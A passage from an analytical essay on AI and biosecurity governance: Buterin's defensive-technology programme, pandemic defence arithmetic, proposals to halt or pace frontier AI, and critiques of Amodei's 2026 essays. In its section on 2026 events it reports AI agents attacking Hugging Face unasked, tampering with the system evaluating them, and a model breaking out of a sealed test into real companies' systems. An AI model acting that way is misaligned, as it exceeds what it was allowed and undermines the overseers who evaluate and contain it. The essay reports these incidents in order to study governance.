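Buterin also argues that where defence is easy, small communities can govern themselves without a powerful protector. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent, and the highlands of South-East Asia, where the anthropologist James Scott thought people had escaped the control of lowland states for centuries. If Buterin is right, better defences would reduce the demand for a guardian. But they can also protect tyrants, as MacAskill feared might happen in star systems that are easy to defend.

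He reports some evidence that people share his fear of central control. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group, which was a company, a government or an international body depending on the poll. A majority preferred the delay every time. However, his followers are not typical of humanity, and their answers had no consequences for them.

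In biology, Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of new diseases, and vaccines that many laboratories can make. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work even against germs nobody has identified yet. They also reduce ordinary illness, so people have a reason to install them before an emergency.

His main example in computing is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could use one to check that a visitor is a real person, or belongs to a certain group, without learning who the visitor is. This reduces fraud without a central register of identities. But the same privacy can also hide people planning an attack, which would hinder a government that relied on watching everyone.

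Buterin praises Community Notes as a defence against misinformation. This system on Twitter (now X) lets users add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so no official has to decide what is true. This requirement also slows the system, so a false post may reach most of its audience before a note appears. The delay is a nuisance in an ordinary argument but could be very harmful in the first hours of an epidemic.

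### When defence has the advantage

The plan works only if defenders can afford to keep up with attackers. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that war between states becomes less likely when defence is easier than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a country can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

Missile defence shows how hard it can be to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. A country that expected its shield to stop a weakened counterattack might be more willing to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Anyone who wants to speed up the development of defensive technologies must ask what their owners could do once protected.

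Faster progress can also help the attacker first and the defender later. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described several kinds of conflict in which this happens. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker can break in through any flaw it finds that the defender has missed.

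| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 10% |

If better AI helps attackers and defenders equally in searching for flaws, security gets much worse before it gets better. Defenders can shorten the dangerous period by searching first, but they must also install the repairs. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can update human bodies that way, so successful defence in computing is weak evidence that defence will succeed in biology.

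Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety while still benefiting from science. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person could follow to cause a catastrophe. Whether instructions are a recipe for ruin depends partly on the circumstances, since a germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. Like Tabarrok's argument about protective inventions, this is a reason to develop defences early.

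But Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people have invented. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He finds easily made, self-copying machines more plausible. He thinks the only protection against such dangers may be to suppress the research that leads to them. If such recipes exist, Buterin's programme can't remove the need for control.

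Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day under present institutions. He admits this is an intuition and suspects it depends on training, with physicists and chemists more aware than economists of how much potential is hidden in matter. This difference may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't help an outsider decide who is right.

Making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem either. Nielsen points out that an obedient system could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do enormous damage, so the amount of power it gives its user matters most. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid a guardian by giving everyone powerful AI.

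Markets supply some kinds of safety better than others. People buy airbags to protect themselves. A shop owner who installs air filters also protects customers' families, who pay nothing, so shops will buy too few. In his January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin discusses new ways to fund such public goods, including matching donations according to how many people support a project. A building code could also require air filters, and this would need only a national government.

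### An engineered pandemic

An engineered germ is a severe test of the programme because an attack could be cheap and the germ would spread by itself. In 2017 Canadian scientists disclosed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from DNA ordered from a company. The work took about half a year and cost about $100,000. It also required expertise, and horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, so the price is a poor estimate of what a successful attack would cost. But it shows that cost alone may not stop a small group.

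Vaccines are likely to come too late if nothing else slows the germ. After Covid, the G7 governments adopted a target of having a vaccine ready 100 days after a new threat is identified, about a third of the time the first Covid vaccines took. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, each infected person passes the germ to three others after five days, and health officials detect it once 10,000 people catch it in a single five-day round. The table compares this with a world where cleaner air and masks have halved the spread.

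| Event | Each person infects 3 | Each person infects 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials detect the germ | Day 21 | Day 57 |
| 80 million people catch it in one round | Day 62 | Day 168 |
| A vaccine is ready | Day 121 | Day 157 |

In the first case, most of the world would probably have caught the germ before the vaccine was ready. In the second, about 100 million people would have, a little over 1% of humanity. If the germ killed half of them, it would be a terrible disaster, but civilisation could survive it. Making and distributing the vaccine would take more time, and infections could multiply elevenfold in another month, so people would need other protection until the doses reached them.

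In the first case, detecting the germ earlier, at 1,000 infections a round, would gain officials only about ten days. Early detection would help much more against a germ that spread for months before making people ill, since doctors would see no sick patients during that time. Laboratories could look for such a germ by routinely reading the genetic material in sewage, without tracking any individual.

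Blocking transmission helps most, because an outbreak dies out without a vaccine if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three others, filters, lamps and masks must together prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For a germ as contagious as measles, which can spread from one person to about 15, they must prevent more than 93%. In a 2022 experiment, ultraviolet lamps reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%, but there is little evidence yet of how many infections they prevent in occupied buildings. The lamps would also do little against a germ that spread mainly by touch or through insects.

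Protection would cost far more than an attack but could still be affordable. If a reusable mask costs $20, equipping 1.6 billion essential workers would cost $32 billion. That is 320,000 times the price of the horsepox project, but only about 0.03% of a year's world output. By comparison, the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by the end of 2024. Defenders would have to buy the equipment before an attack, however, and it might sit in a warehouse for decades.

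Defence of this kind has an important advantage over policing. Bostrom thought that if a germ were deadly enough, one state that failed to watch its citizens could doom everyone. But a country with clean air and enough masks keeps much of its protection even if its neighbours have neither. It doesn't have to overrule them to keep its own people alive, although it would be safer if they were protected too.

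Defence doesn't remove every reason for control, however. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the American biologist Kevin Esvelt recommends protective equipment and germ-killing lights, but he also wants companies to screen orders for DNA and researchers to stop looking for viruses that could cause pandemics. Such rules could give defenders the years they need to prepare, but they have to apply widely, because an attacker can order from a country without them. Agreements among the countries that supply DNA might be enough, and would require far less power than a world state.

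Buterin accepts that his own programme has a similar limit. In his 2025 follow-up, he considers what to do if superintelligent AI arrives before the defences are ready, and one option he discusses is a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

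## Slowing AI development and who would enforce it (2023–2026)

Buterin's temporary cut in computing power is one of several proposals for slowing AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Later proposals range from a worldwide ban to a two-week wait that one company has imposed on itself.

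| Form of control | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Training more capable AI, and research that makes it easier | States, by inspection and if necessary by force | When people can develop AI safely, with no fixed date |
| Denying chips to China | Exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States and its allies | No fixed date, but it would stop working once China made its own |
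| Legal safety tests | Releasing a model that fails | A national agency or licensed testers | For each model, when it passes |
| Legal waiting period | Using a new model to build its successor | A national agency | After 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
| Voluntary pacing | Whatever the company chooses | The company itself | When the company chooses |

### A worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once planned for a benevolent superintelligence, came to believe that nobody should build one with anything like present methods. In Time magazine in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Nate Soares made the full case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody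 can choose what a superintelligence would want, and that one with the wrong aims would kill everyone. They propose making it illegal to run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft agreement the same year. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. The halt would last until people could develop AI safely.

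The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but the halt might not last long without it. Suppose a dangerous system now needs 100,000 chips and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its electricity use, but to find 100 they would have to search ordinary buildings. Control that began like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would then end up closer to the monitoring that Thiel fears. Stopping the research would avoid this, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish.

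Enforcing a halt by air strike raises the same problem Russell faced in 1945. Suppose that bombing a nuclear power's data centre has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills a quarter of humanity. The expected death toll is 200 million, or 2.5% of the world's population. Judged by expected deaths alone, the strike is worthwhile only if AI built there has more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher, but someone who puts it at 1% would consider the strike more dangerous. Supporters of enforcing a halt this way therefore also accept a grave risk of war.

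A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). It would forbid even a system that everyone had good reason to trust. MIRI's condition is better in this respect, although somebody would still have to decide when it had been met.

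### Amodei's two dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei borrows Sagan's image of a civilisation that must survive its own growing powers. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre around 2027. He thinks AI with such abilities might be only one or two years away.

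AI could help small groups kill huge numbers of people. Today, someone able to make a plague is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose, and such people rarely want to make one. AI could give the same ability to an angry person with no training. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

Amodei expects less from biological defences than Buterin does, and would rather stop AI models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about these weapons, which adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by removing its own filters, so he thinks governments may have to require them.

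The other danger is AI-enabled tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey, as some of Hitler's did in 1945. Armed drones and automated surveillance could do the same work without the risk of refusal. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He also thinks several rival powers could each use AI to crush dissent at home. If so, the foreign rivals that Hook and Bostrom counted as a check on tyranny might survive but be unable to help anyone.

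Amodei warns that an overreaction to terrorism could produce an "autocratic surveillance state", and that the AI weapons democracies need against dictatorships could also help their own governments seize power. In January he therefore asked for little state action beyond laws like those in California and New York, which require large developers to disclose their safety practices. He would add stronger rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. He also wanted firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, including a ban on using it for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

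He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed instead to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. China was several years behind in making such chips in quantity, so democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. This helps only if the companies in those democracies don't use up the time racing one another, so he also wanted a common legal framework for them.

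Amodei's essay relies heavily on his claim that the passage is inevitable. If nobody can prevent powerful AI, it makes little sense to ask whether humanity has consented to it. But such predictions can be wrong, as Kennedy's was about the spread of nuclear weapons. AI may well be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, but companies that say so also help make it hard to contain.

### Too much regulation or too little

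Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Two other reviewers thought the remedies needed work, for opposite reasons.

In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, agrees with most of Amodei's principles but worries that legislators will ignore them. He thinks Amodei should have kept the distinction between powerful AI and what Frazier calls "Boring AI" clear throughout, so that fear of the first does not produce needless rules for the second. He wants laws to fund the collection of evidence on whether they work, and to expire unless legislators renew them.

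He also doubts that exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue protects small ones, because start-ups say the rules still burden them. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow could increase the concentration of power that Amodei fears.

These are good suggestions for most software. But Frazier would also reserve regulation of frontier AI for "proven, empirical risks", which is harder to defend. Nobody can prove a risk of extinction by observing an extinction, so a legislature that waits for proof has to rely on smaller incidents, which may not happen first.

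Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI blogger, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the present course is likely to kill everyone and that Amodei's remedies are far too small. He agrees with Amodei that China should be denied chips, but not that it should be treated so openly as an enemy.

Mowshowitz first objects that Amodei misrepresents the pessimists. Amodei wrote that their argument assumes an AI devoted to one narrow goal. Mowshowitz replies that power is useful for almost any set of goals, so an AI with a hundred aims could have as much reason to seek it as an AI with one. This correction is fair, but it doesn't show that real systems will seek power. Amodei says that depends on how developers train them.

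The second objection is about the burden of proof. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who compared the essay with Anthropic's 2023 position that it should act as though the situation might be very dangerous until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of danger. Both rules can be reasonable, since the first covered a company's own conduct and the second covered what a government may impose on others. But a company that lobbies for the second rule can weaken the protection it promised under the first.

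Mowshowitz's most useful point may be that Amodei said nothing about building the capacity to slow AI down later. Ways to track chips, verify what data centres are doing and communicate with China take years to develop, and preparing them doesn't commit anyone to a halt. Bostrom made a similar case for preparing surveillance in advance, but equipment that counts chips is much less dangerous if misused than equipment that watches everyone.

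### Real threats and lost freedoms

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, worries about who would hold such powers. In July 2026 he published *All Watched Over* on the blog Windows on Theory. The title comes from a 1967 poem about "machines of loving grace", a phrase Amodei had used for an earlier essay about AI's benefits. There, Amodei imagined AI systems deciding how to distribute resources to people. To Barak this looks like a parent rewarding their children, or a benevolent dictator. Goertzel had openly proposed something similar and called it a nanny.

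Barak argues mainly from history. There really were many Soviet spies in the United States when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for Communists, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance. In both cases, Barak writes, people later realised that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He thinks that pursuing perfect safety from AI would fail and take away people's liberty. He writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he doesn't trust a government, a safety-minded company or a well-behaved AI with sole control.

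The examples show that a threat can be real and the response still excessive. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because neither spies nor terrorists could have killed everyone, and Americans could later judge the response and undo some of the damage. The Senate censured McCarthy in 1954, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. The examples therefore support control that courts, journalists and voters can reverse, rather than no control at all.

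Barak would accept that, since he wants safeguards and asks people to be empirical about both the risks and the remedies. The rising cost of AI is a harder problem for him. Personal computers spread power because they became small and cheap, but he admits that the best AI systems need ever larger data centres. Preventing a monopoly may itself require a strong government to act against companies.

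The May 2026 Quillette essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* accepts far more risk than Barak does. It describes nuclear weapons and superintelligence as dangers that people can't escape without giving up enormous benefits. It grants that a superintelligence may be impossible to control and could "destroy us all". It still recommends going ahead, because AI could cure diseases that are killing people now, and because most people would choose a possible death later over a certain death soon.

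The nuclear comparison is the weaker half of the case. The essay credits nuclear weapons with preventing another world war, and estimates that a non-nuclear one might kill more than 90 million people. But it says that a nuclear war could kill billions. If that means two billion, keeping the weapons saves lives only if they make a world war at least 22 times less likely. They may have, but the essay doesn't show it. Deterrence works because leaders on both sides are afraid to die, and the essay gives no reason to think a superintelligence would fear humans in the same way.

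The essay's medical argument is stronger, although its figures are loose. It says that halting progress towards superintelligence could quickly cause more than a billion deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a halt would have to delay cures for nearly everything by roughly 17 years to cause that many. Bostrom analyses the same trade-off more carefully in his surgery model and often recommends a short delay.

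The essay also gives little support to anyone who wants humanity to grow up in freedom. On its view, people will enjoy the benefits of superintelligence for as long as they can and then deal with the consequences "as best we can", but they aren't expected to learn to handle it. Humanity would therefore accept the risk of dying without the hope of growing up.

### The attacks of 2026 and Amodei's change of mind

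By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the most advanced AI with aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. It proposed that independent experts test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed, but only over those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. He added that AI might later become more like nuclear material, and that governments might then need stronger powers.

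In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to interfere with the system evaluating their performance. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill at cooking worryingly powerful* adds that Anthropic's model Claude had broken out of a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies.

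These attacks test the learning argument because they were small failures that everyone survived. Amodei (2026) learned from them. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but he had also said that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, so the change was consistent with his own standard.

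He proposed three steps for "pacing the frontier", also the title of a letter from AI company staff. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

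OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he didn't expect research to slow, though he thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could worsen the second of Amodei's dangers. A company that kept its best system to itself would protect the public from criminals who might misuse it, but it would also have powers that nobody outside could match.

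Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he asks why the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader in a race can gain from a rule that slows everyone, which is a reason to have someone else write the rule rather than to go without one.

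### Governments refuse and companies continue

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese objection has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei paired his call for a slowdown with chip restrictions on China and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. He was asking China to accept limits while behind and to stay behind. The Baruch Plan had a similar defect. Offering to relax some chip controls in return for verified limits would appeal more to China, though it would give up part of the lead Amodei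 wants to keep.

The two governments took a smaller step in September, announcing further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is encouraging that this channel came before any comparable disaster, though it doesn't stop either country from building any AI system.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If each company had an independent 95% chance of keeping such a promise each year, the chance that all six would keep it for five years would be about 21%.

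In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation instead, though he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* gives the fullest summary of his five principles. Under these principles, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, which would partly address the worry about companies keeping dangerous systems to themselves. All frontier companies would have to admit outside evaluators.

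The fourth principle is a speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation can improve, so one very large improvement could still be dangerous. His fifth principle partly addresses this by letting an agency stop models that pass certain levels of ability without matching progress in safety. He didn't say what those levels should be.

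Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It adopted its own waiting period, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this lasts only 14 days. That would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it mostly shows that a company can follow such a rule. Diario TI reports that Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

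Not all of Anthropic's competitors stopped when it did. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he had hoped that slowing down might allow an extra year or two for safety research. A delay that long would use up the American lead unless chip controls widened that lead or China slowed down too. By his figures, then, the second step of his plan may not achieve its full benefit without the third.

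In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. The company hopes to stay near the front so that its safety practices influence everyone else, but this also encourages everyone else to race. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the best of those practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set a good example without leading.

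### Who decides for whom

Little of this is paternalism. A law that blocks a model because it could help someone spread a plague protects third parties, just as a law that closes a dangerous laboratory does. Frazier mentions proposals in Utah and Washington state that would make companies remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI companion. These come closer to paternalism because they would protect users from their own choices, so Mill's objection applies to them much more directly.

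A worldwide halt would also overrule dying people who would take the risk for a cure. This isn't paternalism, because their gamble would endanger everyone else. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as continued work on medical AI that doesn't need a superintelligence. MIRI's draft would leave existing AI applications in use.

Chip controls are harder to justify. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. But they have not asked the United States to protect them by holding back their country's technology. If the purpose is instead to protect other countries from conquest, the controls resemble an arms embargo, and the case for them depends on how likely that conquest is. Amodei would let countries that met his coalition's standards join it and share the chips. This would make the controls fairer and more like those of the Montreal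 Protocol.

A company that goes ahead imposes a risk on everyone, even if it has been careful, and a company that chooses to slow down restricts only itself. Voluntary pacing therefore leaves the largest decision to the least cautious company.

A regulator could change that. Freedom Bunker, though, quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and never about aligning the officials who would control it. That may be a fair criticism of the November essay, but in June Amodei had proposed limits on the regulator's powers. An American agency would also answer to courts, elections and a free press, and people could compare its decisions with those of other countries, so it would be much less dangerous than a world authority.

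An American agency would still answer only to Americans, who are about 4% of the people it would protect or put at risk. Someone in Nigeria or Brazil has no vote on whether Anthropic trains its next model, and would have none if the agency decided whether to allow it.
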